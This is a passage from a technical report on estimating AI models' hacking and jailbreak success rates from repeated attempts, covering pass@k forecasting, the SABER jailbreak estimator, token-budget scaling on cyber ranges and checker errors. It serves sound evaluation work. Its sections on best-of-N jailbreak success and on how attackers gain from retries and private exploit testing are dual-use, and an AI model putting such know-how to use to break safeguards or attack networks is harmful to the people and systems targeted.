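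Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude from such differences that so-called noninformative priors are not neutral when an event has never occurred. Both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior put half their weight on values of p above 50%, which few people would believe about a rare event. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-rays caused no serious reaction in 167 patients, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and with a prior built around that figure, the expected rate is 0.022% and the 95% upper bound is 0.11%.

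For a hacking task, the prior could come from similar tasks or from earlier models. That is better than ignoring what is already known, but it carries a risk that is mostly absent in the medical example. A new model may have an ability that every earlier model lacked, in which case a prior based on those models would make a short run of failures look more reassuring than it is.

Using the upper bound to be on the safe side does not avoid the problem. Winkler and colleagues describe a screening test for newborns that had given about 13,000 correct negative results before one author's daughter tested positive. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-alarm rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while using the full distribution for that rate put it at 5.3%. The cautiously high false-alarm rate had made her risk look too small. Similarly, if capability testers use the upper bound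 for an old model as their baseline, they will understate how much a new model adds.

### A clean record at every stage

Some tests divide a long task into milestones and start the model from a prepared state at each one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out what a record of failures at every milestone implies for a whole campaign. In one example, the model has failed ten times at each of four milestones. They ask how many tries at single milestones an attacker could make while the chance of completing all four stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence.

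The record covers at least 169 tries if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but only 10 if the attacker keeps the progress made so far. The 40 failures are compatible with a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone. An attacker who starts over after each failure needs four successes in a row, which at that rate happen about once in 17,000 starts. An attacker who keeps progress needs four successes anywhere in the sequence, and there are 210 ways to place four successes among ten tries. While the risk is small, doubling the number of tries roughly doubles it for the attacker who starts over and multiplies it by about 16 for the attacker who keeps progress.

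These figures assume that the success rates measured from prepared states are also upper limits during the real campaign, whatever happened earlier in it. Testing each milestone separately cannot confirm this. Suppose that two milestones both depend on whether the target runs software that the model handles well, and 10% of targets do. Each milestone then has a 10% success rate. The chance of passing both in two tries is also 10%, because a model that passes the first will also pass the second. Multiplying the two rates would give only 1%.

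### Forecasting a whole suite

When a test has many tasks, the tasks themselves can supply the prior. The usual method assumes that p varies across tasks according to a Beta distribution with unknown parameters α and β. The number of successes c in n runs of a task then follows a Beta-binomial distribution:

$$P(c)=\binom{n}{c}\frac{B(c+\alpha,\;n-c+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

A computer searches for the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. The forecast for pass@k is then 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β), for any k. The method treats a task with no successes as evidence that more of the distribution lies near zero, not as proof that the task is impossible.

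Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, recommend this approach over the older method of fitting a straight line to the measured part of the success curve on logarithmic axes. Ordinary regression assumes that the points are independent and equally precise, but these points all come from the same runs, and some are much more precise than others. The line can also have the wrong slope, because many moderately hard tasks may dominate the curve at first and hide the few very hard ones that determine how slowly failures disappear later.

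The tests used benchmarks for which 10,000 attempts per problem were already available. With 10,000 runs in total, or about 50 to 100 per problem, the Beta-binomial forecasts followed the measured curves more closely than the alternatives. The straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100%. An earlier way of fitting a Beta distribution, from Schaeffer and colleagues, underestimated success rates for large numbers of attempts because it overestimated the number of nearly impossible tasks.

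Kazdan and colleagues also changed how runs are divided among problems. Their procedure always gives the next run to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest runs. Extra runs on easy problems add little, because a problem with a p of 25% is almost as certain to be solved within 1,000 attempts as one with a p of 75%. In theory, the most valuable runs are on problems with p near 1/(2k), which is 1 in 2,000 when k is 1,000. The new allocation had a clear advantage in simulations. For example, when half the problems were easy and half impossible, giving each problem the same number of runs made the forecast too high, because the results did not distinguish impossible problems from hard ones. On the real benchmarks, the team found it difficult to isolate the new allocation's contribution.

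### SABER, step by step

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a similar method for predicting how often jailbreaks succeed. It has three steps.

1. Make n attempts at each harmful request and count the successes.
2. Fit α and β to these counts with the Beta-binomial formula.
3. Take the share of requests that succeeded at least once in n attempts, success@n, and extend it to a larger number of attempts, N:

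$$\text{success@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{success@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The last step uses the power law, whose exponent is α when p follows a Beta distribution. Dividing the failure rate at N by the failure rate at n cancels the law's constant factor and leaves (n/N)^α. Because the formula starts from a measured success rate, it corrects some of the error from a poorly fitting Beta distribution.

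Suppose that 75% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and that α is 0.4. At 1,000 attempts, the 25% failure rate is multiplied by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4, so the forecast success rate is 90%. At 10,000 attempts it is 96%. The formula also gives the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate, which is about 5,600 for 95%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, with 12 combinations of attack method, target model and automated grader. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true curve. SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. In one combination, the true success rate was 92.6%, SABER's forecast was 89.4% and the baseline's was 77.2%.

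The baseline is easy to beat because it puts each request's observed success rate into the one-task formula, which gives no chance of success to any request that failed all hundred attempts. SABER's small absolute error is therefore better evidence for it than the comparison with the baseline. But the two target models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, are old and small, and the forecast extends to only ten times as many attempts as were tested.

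The Beta distribution passed a statistical check in 9 of the 12 combinations. In the other three, the fit was borderline or too many requests had success rates close to 0% or 100%. SABER's remaining errors were more often underestimates, which are worse than overestimates in a safety test. Feng and colleagues also give a version for cases where a share π of requests can never succeed. It multiplies the forecast by 1 − π, so the curve levels off below 100%. Failed runs alone cannot establish such a ceiling, because they cannot show that p is exactly zero.

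In a simulation that divided 10,000 runs among tasks, the estimate of α was most stable with about ten runs on each of 1,000 tasks. If p does follow a Beta distribution, a tester with a fixed number of runs should therefore prefer many tasks to many runs per task.

### Why more tasks do not settle the question

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, asked what can be learned from the same counts without the Beta assumption. With n runs per task, the pooled counts do not in general determine pass@k for any k above n, even if unlimited tasks from the same source remove the effect of chance on those counts.

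The three tests described earlier, all with a pass@1 of 1%, illustrate the case n = 1. One run per task measures only the average of p, so pass@100 could be anything from 1% to 63%. A second run per task also gives the average of p², a third gives the average of p³, and so on. Pass@k depends on these averages up to the k-th power. Adding tasks makes the estimates of the first n averages more precise but doesn't directly measure the averages of higher powers.

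Two suites can give the same results in a few test runs and still differ widely after many attempts. Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt solves a task, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the first suite. In the second, p is about 21% for half the tasks and about 79% for the other half. With three runs per task, both suites give the same result. A quarter of the tasks are never solved, a quarter are solved once, a quarter twice and a quarter three times. After 20 attempts, however, 4.8% of the tasks in the first suite are still unsolved, compared with 0.4% in the second. After 1,000 attempts, 0.1% are unsolved in the first suite and practically none in the second, because the second has no tasks with a p near zero.

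Singh and Singh construct the same kind of pair for 64 runs per task. One distribution is again even, and the other has a finite number of separate values. Their counts are identical, so a tester could not tell them apart even with a million tasks and 64 runs on each. As attempts increase, however, failures follow a power law in the first and eventually fall exponentially in the second.

To see how much this matters in practice, they took the logs of Brown and colleagues, with 10,000 answers per problem, and treated the measured success rates as the true ones. They then calculated every failure rate at k = 1,000 that would be compatible with the counts from 16 or 64 runs per problem:

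| Benchmark and model | Failure rate at 1,000 attempts | Compatible with 16 runs | Compatible with 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 runs, the highest failure rate compatible with the results is between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. The factor is largest for Llama-3-70B on MATH, but the success rate there is between 92.4% and almost 100%, so a defender should expect the attack to work either way. The uncertainty on CodeContests is more worrying for a risk estimate because the success rate could be anywhere from 22% to 50%, even though the factor is only 1.5.

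With 64 runs the ranges become very narrow, even though 1,000 attempts is still far beyond the data. How narrow depends on how the values of p are distributed. For the evenly spread distribution, the upper end of the range is still 22% above the lower end. The calculation also assumes the counts are known exactly, while a real test with a hundred or so tasks would leave more uncertainty.

### A forecast that missed one hard problem

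The GSM8K data show how a Beta-binomial forecast can go wrong. Llama-3-70B solved each of 126 of the 127 problems in more than 20% of its answers, but solved the remaining one in only 13 of 10,000 (0.13%). That problem still has a 27% chance of being unsolved after 1,000 attempts, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.21% failure rate across all 127 problems.

A Beta distribution is smooth, so when nearly all the values lie above 20%, it assigns very little probability to values near 0.1%. Singh and Singh fitted one to the counts from 64 runs, using slightly smoothed success rates, and the forecast failure rate was 0.001%. The low end of their 95% interval was more than 85 times as high. In the other three cases, the forecast failure rate was too high by 6% to 43% of their central estimate.

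The GSM8K error matters little to an attacker who picks a problem at random, because a 99.999% chance of success is no different in practice from 99.8%. But a defender may be relying on the one system that is hard to break, and the forecast gives almost no useful information about that system.

Singh and Singh also give a simple bound that needs no Beta distribution and allows for a limited number of tasks. First count the tasks with no success in n runs, and calculate a standard 95% confidence interval, from a to b, for their share among all tasks of this kind. Then, for any k of at least n,

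$$a^{k/n} \;\le\; 1-\text{pass@}k \;\le\; b$$

The upper limit holds because extra attempts cannot turn a solved task into an unsolved one. The lower limit is what the failure rate would be if all tasks were equally hard, which is when repetition helps most.

If a tester runs 100 tasks 16 times each and 20 tasks remain unsolved, the interval for the unsolved share is 13% to 29%. After 32 attempts per task, the unsolved share must then lie between 1.6% and 29%. After 1,000 attempts, the lower limit is practically zero, so the tester can conclude only that the attacker solves at least 71% of such tasks.

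The same bound applies to a suite on which the model never succeeds. If all 1,600 runs across the hundred tasks fail, a is 96.4%, and raising it to the power 1,000/16 gives about 10%. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts per task could therefore still solve as many as 90% of the tasks.

### What the forecasts are good for

Singh and Singh do not reject the Beta-binomial method, but they argue that testers should judge it by how well it predicts results that were not used to fit it. They also argue that testers should report three kinds of figures separately: success rates measured directly for k up to n, the range compatible with the counts, and forecasts that depend on a chosen distribution.

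Testers can run such a check on their own data. With 100 runs per task, they can fit the distribution to the first 10, forecast pass@100 and compare the forecast with the measured value. A large error would show that the distribution is wrong for this suite. If the error is small, testers can trust a forecast for 1,000 attempts somewhat more, but a group of tasks with p near 1 in 1,000 could have little effect on pass@100 and still make the 1,000-attempt forecast wrong.

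This also qualifies the advice to spread runs over many tasks. Ten runs on each of 1,000 tasks may give the most stable estimate of α, but they give little evidence of whether a Beta distribution describes the hardest tasks. A sensible compromise is to run the whole suite a few times and then use most of the remaining runs on the tasks the model has not solved. The forecast helps evaluators decide how many runs that will take.

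Another option is to measure how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, which is more informative than recording success or failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the largest of these probabilities to much larger numbers of queries. This method can use a probability of one in a million, whereas a handful of pass-or-fail runs would almost certainly record only failures. It suits short answers, for which testers can calculate probabilities from the model's output. It is much harder to apply to a hacking agent whose success depends on hundreds of commands and a network's replies.

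The successful forecasts so far concern mathematics problems, programming problems and jailbreaks, and mostly predict results for 10 to 100 times as many attempts as were run per task. Kazdan and colleagues note that developers may need to forecast several powers of ten further, and that they could not measure any success probability p below 1 in 10,000 with their own data. Their method also assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from failures. A cyber range is often a single task, so there is no suite of tasks to fit a distribution to. If a model has failed on it ten times, the forecast for a hundred attempts depends mostly on the prior.

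## How success grows with effort inside one attempt

Estimates of success over many attempts start from p, the chance that one run succeeds, and p depends on how long the run may last. A model that never breaks into a network within 10 million tokens may do so regularly with 100 million, and testers could not discover this from short runs, however many they did. An attacker with more computing power than the testers can make a single run longer (serial effort) or do more runs, each starting from nothing (parallel effort). A longer run gives the model time to explore, notice mistakes and build on what it has found.

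### Continue or start again

Let F(t) be the chance that one run on a particular task succeeds within t tokens. An attacker who divides a total budget B equally among k independent runs succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-\left(1-F(B/k)\right)^k$$

With k = 1, this is F(B). Whether a larger k helps depends on when in a run successes tend to occur. Suppose a run has used 10 million tokens without success, and the attacker can pay for 10 million more. If 20% of runs succeed within 10 million tokens and 30% within 20 million, then 10 of every 80 runs still unsuccessful at 10 million succeed by 20 million. Continuing therefore has a 12.5% chance of success, while a fresh run has a 20% chance, so it is better to start again. If only 5% succeed within 10 million tokens and 30% within 20 million, it is better to continue, because continuing has a 26% chance and a fresh run has 5%.

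The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines on four subnetworks. It is an extreme case of late success, because AISI found that no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An attacker who split 100 million tokens into ten runs of 10 million would therefore fail every time. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, which suggests that p is 60% for a run of that size. If so, an attacker who had a billion tokens and could reset the target could make ten such runs, with a 99.99% chance of at least one success.

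### Reading success against tokens

Testers do not need a separate test for every budget. They can let each run continue to a high limit, note when it succeeds, and work out afterwards what a lower limit would have shown. McFadyen and colleagues define the resulting curve as

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t)$$

Here N is the number of runs, s_i is the final score of run i (1 for success and 0 for failure in most tests), and κ_i is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The term in bold equals 1 if the run reached its final score within t tokens and 0 otherwise. For a pass-or-fail test, S(t) is the share of runs that succeeded within t tokens.

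Suppose five runs each have a limit of 50 million tokens. Three succeed, after 1, 4 and 30 million tokens, and two reach the limit without succeeding. The success rate is 20% at 2.5 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at the full limit. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded three failures, and could not have known that one of them would have succeeded after 20 million more. Statisticians call such results censored, because they show only that a run had not succeeded by the time it was stopped.

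Estimating success at a small budget from the early part of a longer run assumes that the model would have behaved the same way under the tighter limit. A model told it has little time might skip checks or try the most obvious attack first, so these estimates are slightly less trustworthy than results from tests run at the small budget.

These curves usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step multiplies the budget by the same factor. A straight line on such an axis means that each doubling of the budget brings the same gain, so each further gain takes more tokens than the last. For example, going from 25 to 50 million tokens brings the same improvement as going from 1 to 2 million, but takes 25 million additional tokens instead of 1 million.

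### Hacking tasks at 50 million tokens

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published a study of how far such curves rise in cybersecurity. Each ran part of its private collection of hacking tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular 1,000 turns. A model cannot process that much history at once, so both used some form of compaction, which condenses the history to fit.

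Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Over the whole range of budgets, each doubling raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 10 to 50 million tokens takes 2.3 doublings, so the tasks solved only in that range amount to about 3.5% of all tasks per doubling. AISI later reported still higher scores for the latest models at budgets above 100 million tokens.

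Older models' success rates leveled off at smaller budgets, while recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Old and new models used the same type of scaffold, so AISI attributes the difference at least partly to the models, though it could not precisely separate their effect from the scaffold's. AISI also warns that it made too few runs to estimate the success rates exactly, and that more runs might shift the curves and plateaus.

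The relationship between task length and token use may help explain why success rises by equal steps with each doubling of effort. AISI examined 78 of its hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. For each task, it compared the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed with the time a skilled human would need. Tokens grew roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1. At that rate, a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, even in the most efficient run.

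If a suite has equal numbers of tasks that take one to two hours, two to four hours, and four to eight hours, each doubling of the budget lets the model solve a similar number of new tasks. In that case, the steady climb is partly due to how the testers chose their tasks. If most of the tasks were about the same length, the same model's curve would rise steeply around that length and be nearly flat elsewhere. A gain of 3.5% per doubling on AISI's tasks therefore does not predict how many more company networks an attacker could breach by doubling the budget.

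### How the cap changes the time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Testers estimate it by fitting a falling S-shaped curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses the chosen level. For example, AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, given 2.5 million tokens per task. The 16 minutes describe the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

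Long tasks need more tokens, so a token cap cuts them off first and lowers the time horizon. AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's time horizon at 80% reliability from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models available at the time, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the 2-hour one and could fairly be read as "longer than the suite can reliably measure". In AISI's description of the suite from shortly before, the longest task takes 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. At first, AISI could not calculate a horizon without the lower cap. Its later analysis used a penalised fit, which gives a finite answer even when a model solves nearly everything, but in that case the answer depends partly on the penalty.

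Even if we take these figures at face value, the horizon grew only sevenfold while the budget grew twentyfold. If a shortage of tokens were the only limit, we would expect the horizon to grow at least twentyfold, given the relation between human time and tokens. The smaller gain suggests that on longer tasks the models also fail for reasons that more tokens would not fix.

The token cap also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI compared models released over the previous year and found that the trend in the best horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a horizon that doubles every four months at the lower cap would double every two and a half months at the higher one, growing 28-fold in a year instead of 8-fold. The trend is steeper because newer models gain more from additional tokens, so the gap between generations widens as the budget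 rises. These trends depend on a handful of models. When AISI left out one model at a time from its earlier estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time, the result ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months.

### Five benchmarks outside hacking

Hacking gives a model unusually good opportunities to test its own work, so similar gains elsewhere are not a given. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues published a comparison across several fields. They tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks:

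- TerminalBench, 86 tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, 100 repairs and changes to real software
- FrontierMath, 12 problems in advanced mathematics
- Humanity's Last Exam, 100 expert questions from many subjects, with multiple-choice questions removed
- HealthBench, 100 difficult medical conversations

Every model used the same simple scaffold, with compaction, and ran ten times on each task. In five of the ten runs, the model was told after each answer whether it was correct. Token limits ranged from 5 to 30 million per run. McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's results on 71 short hacking tasks, with 50 million tokens per run, and on The Last Ones, with 100 million.

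They then looked at how much a model gains when its budget rises from the largest that others normally use for a benchmark to the limit in their own study. The last column below shows that gain divided by the number of doublings between the two budgets. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which uses its own points.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per doubling |
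|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench is close to FrontierMath in the last column, even though its total gain is small, like those of SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. Its gain is small because the study raised the token budget by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely rose with a budget 625 times larger. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, since it comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

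The choice of starting budget also explains why two accounts of this research seem to contradict each other. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved results on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, whereas McFadyen and colleagues describe both as having little headroom. Published SWE-Bench Pro tests stop a model after 50 to 250 turns, which the researchers convert to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens. The time limits others use for TerminalBench correspond to between 932,000 and 7.3 million tokens. A comparison that starts at 1 million tokens, near the bottom of these ranges, includes most of the improvement, which a comparison starting at the top would leave out.

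How much a published score understates what a model could achieve with more effort depends partly on the test's budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same model might gain a good deal from more turns if the test stopped after 50, but almost nothing if it stopped after 250.

Newer models did better at large budgets mainly because they could solve more tasks and solved them more consistently. Reductions in token use were less consistent. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it, and measured reliability as the share of runs that succeeded on such tasks. Reach matters more for an attacker who can retry on a private copy, because more runs can make up for low reliability but may not solve a task outside the model's reach.

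AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### What counts as a plateau

McFadyen and colleagues judged whether a curve had levelled off by its growth over the last doubling of tokens before the limit. They called growth weak if it was less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points per doubling. By this measure, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the short hacking tasks. But each model had 355 runs (71 tasks with five runs each), so two successes after 25 million tokens were enough for a model to count as still improving. The 8% of tasks that AISI's models solved only after 10 million tokens are stronger evidence that the rise is substantial.

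HealthBench shows the clearest plateau, and McFadyen and colleagues offer several possible reasons for it. The questions may depend on what a model already knows, the automatic grader may not detect further improvement, or the scaffold may not suit the task. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving.

A flat curve can also mean that the runs had already ended. The study stopped a run when the model had given essentially the same answer three or more times in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro, when models learned whether their answers were right, 69% of runs ended with a correct solution, 31% ended because the model was repeating itself, and only 0.3% reached the limit of 30 million tokens. At least in this scaffold, these models run out of ideas before they run out of tokens, but the result doesn't show what they could achieve with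 30 million tokens if something pushed them to try a different approach. On TerminalBench, 13% of runs reached the limit, which is consistent with its curve still rising.

On The Last Ones, where a plateau appears depends on the chosen score, which is usually the average number of steps completed out of 32. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an early version of the model averaged 22 steps and completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, so the other seven runs must have averaged about 18 steps. The average across all runs was still growing at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version's average levelled off within the limit, at a high value that left little room to grow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, but at a low value, probably because the next steps were beyond it. Two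 flat curves can therefore have opposite implications for a defender, depending on the height of the plateau.

Results from software engineering are also mixed. According to AISI, METR's tests suggest that gains at high token budgets may not continue for all software tasks. But AISI also notes that a recent model, using up to a billion tokens, made progress that earlier models could not on MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A human engineer would have needed weeks for the same work. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where a model can check its work and recover from mistakes, and that they may help less where feedback is missing, late or unreliable.

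### One run or ten from the same budget

Extra tokens can be split across several runs. McFadyen and colleagues used their existing runs to calculate how often tasks would be solved if a fixed total were divided among 1, 2, 5 or 10 runs, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. The table gives the averages when the total equals the limit for one full run, and the total at which ten short runs begin to beat a single long one.

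| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten runs do better from a total of |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million tokens |

On HealthBench, a model does nearly all it can in the first few thousand tokens, so a longer run adds little, while a new run gives it another chance at a good answer. HealthBench awards partial credit, so success here means a score above the median of 0.38. In the software tests, a run needs a few hundred thousand to a few million tokens before it has much chance of success. Repeating shorter runs helps little because each one ends before the task is finished.

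The advantage of ten runs over one long run shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models all did better with one long run, even at the full limit, and Opus 4.6 did so on TerminalBench as well. Newer models can apparently recover from mistakes that would have ruined an older model's run, so they lose more from restarting.

There is no equivalent comparison for the hacking tasks, but a rough calculation is possible for The Last Ones, which no model completed with less than 30 million tokens. Splitting a token budget evenly across ten runs could not have done better than using it all on one run until the total exceeded 300 million. An attacker facing a similar network would need runs long enough to finish the job before adding more runs could help. The figures for ten runs also assume that someone can recognise which run worked.

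### Zero Energy

The most recent evidence comes from Zero Energy, a network that AISI spent five months building and that is much harder than The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Engadget, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

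The models had no safeguards and faced no active defenders. The router configuration error that gave them extra access let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network without first breaking into the machines on its edge. In a statement that Mathur quotes, AISI described this as a starting position of "assumed compromise", although the models still had no login. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and test starting positions both inside and outside the network.

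Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429. With the March study's limit of 50 million tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored at most 50% instead of 100%. The fastest run cost about $50, or about 22 million tokens at the median run's price per token. With a limit of 10 million tokens, all twelve runs would therefore probably have failed.

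Twelve failures give a 95% upper bound of 22% on p, but only for runs of 10 million tokens. The twelve successes in longer runs give a lower bound of 78% by the same method. No calculation based only on the number of short runs could have predicted this difference, because it accounts for uncertainty from chance and not from the budget. A curve might have given some warning if the testers had also recorded partial progress, such as how many machines the model controlled when it stopped.

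More tokens could hardly raise these two models' success rate under the same conditions. Against a security team, though, a typical run would have to go unnoticed for about fifteen hours. On the other hand, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

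### Why a fixed cap is still useful

Fixed budgets are still useful because scores from different budgets are hard to compare. On The Last Ones, for example, AISI ran the early models GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only up to 10 million tokens and later models up to 100 million, so a fair comparison of all of them must use results at 10 million tokens or below. For tracking progress, McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing all models with the same protocol and the same budgets, over a range wide enough to include large ones.

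McFadyen and colleagues point out that the left end of the curve, where budgets are small, shows what people with few resources could do with a model, while the right end shows what a well-funded group could achieve. A test that reported only the highest score would not show when an attack became cheap. Both Astra models reached 100% on Zero Energy, and only the difference in time and cost shows that the newer one helps an attacker more.

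Even a single cap affects the results, because the 60% difference in AISI's trend comes from the cap alone. Token prices also change. As AISI notes, falling prices make large budgets accessible to more people, so a token cap that once matched what an ordinary attacker could afford will eventually fall well below it. A token cap is better for comparing models, but a dollar cap would be more informative for tracking what attackers can do.

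Testers can use a single set of runs with a high token limit both to compare a new model with old ones, by reading the curve at 2.5 million tokens, and to estimate risk, by reading it at the full budget. AISI now tests its models at several budgets and is trying to define a minimum informative budget, the point beyond which more tokens don't let a model solve new tasks. It is also working on ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs, because modest gains on hard tasks take several times as many tokens, and the cost per success eventually rises.

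Readers can make such comparisons only if testers state their limits, and most do not. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 papers, leaderboards and company reports with results on the benchmarks they studied. They found no stated token limit in 42, no stated time limit in 47 and no stated number of runs per task in 34.

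## Choosing among outputs and learning between attempts

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k outputs works, even if nobody could tell which one. An attacker has to find that output among the failures, so the score can be too high for attackers who can't always recognize a working output. The score also leaves out any learning between attempts, so it can be too low for attackers who learn from their failures.

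### A checker that makes mistakes

Suppose each output works with probability p, and the checker accepts working outputs with probability t and faulty ones with probability f. The attacker draws outputs until the checker accepts one, and then uses it. On any draw, the chance of a working output that the checker accepts is pt, and the chance of a faulty one that it accepts is (1 − p)f. The first accepted output therefore works with probability

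$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

If 1% of outputs work (p), and the checker accepts 90% of working outputs (t) and 5% of faulty ones (f), then about 100 of 10,000 outputs work. The checker accepts about 90 of these and about 495 of the 9,900 faulty ones, so only about 15% of the 585 accepted outputs work.

The number of draws does not appear in the formula. Drawing more makes it likelier that the checker accepts something, but the accepted output is no more likely to work:

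| Maximum number of draws | Pass@k | Chance that the first accepted output exists and works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 15% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 15% |

False acceptances reduce the chance that the first accepted output works far more than missed working outputs do. A checker that never missed a working output (t = 100%) would raise that chance only from 15% to 17%, while cutting f from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 65%. With the same checker and a stronger model (p = 30%), the first accepted output works 89% of the time. Checker errors therefore matter most for tasks with a very low p, which are also the tasks where pass@k implies the largest gains from repetition.

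Checking an output twice helps if the checks' errors are independent. An output that passes both checks then works 77% of the time. But if the attacker tests exploits on a copy of the target that lacks one of the real network's defences, an exploit which that defence would block can pass every time, so a second test adds nothing.

Even a poor checker is useful to an attacker who can try several accepted outputs on the real target. If each accepted output has a 15% chance of working, trying 18 of them gives a 95% chance of at least one success. Without a checker, the attacker would need 299 tries on the real target for the same chance. The total number of draws is about the same, roughly 310 on average with the checker, but nearly all the failures happen in private, where they cannot trigger a closure.

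### Voting when there is no checker

Someone who can't test answers can still ask the model many times and take the most common answer. Bay and Yearick explain that this soon stops helping because the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often, usually within a few dozen draws. If a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote over a thousand draws almost always picks the wrong answer, even though pass@1000 for that question is practically 100%.

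Learned graders have a similar limit. Bay and Yearick cite an earlier finding by Brown and colleagues that voting and selection by a reward model (a model trained to score answers) both stopped improving after several hundred samples, while pass@k kept rising on the same samples. Bay and Yearick consider perfect checkers rare outside areas such as programming, formal proofs and questions with an answer key, and even a test suite can pass an incorrect program.

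Pass@1 is therefore a better guide than pass@k to how well a model can help an attacker who cannot test its advice. The share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right would be better still, but few tests report it.

### Exploits and laboratory work

An exploit is close to the ideal case because the attacker can test it on a private copy of the target. False acceptances are rare as long as the copy resembles the target, and the attacker gets the result within seconds or minutes.

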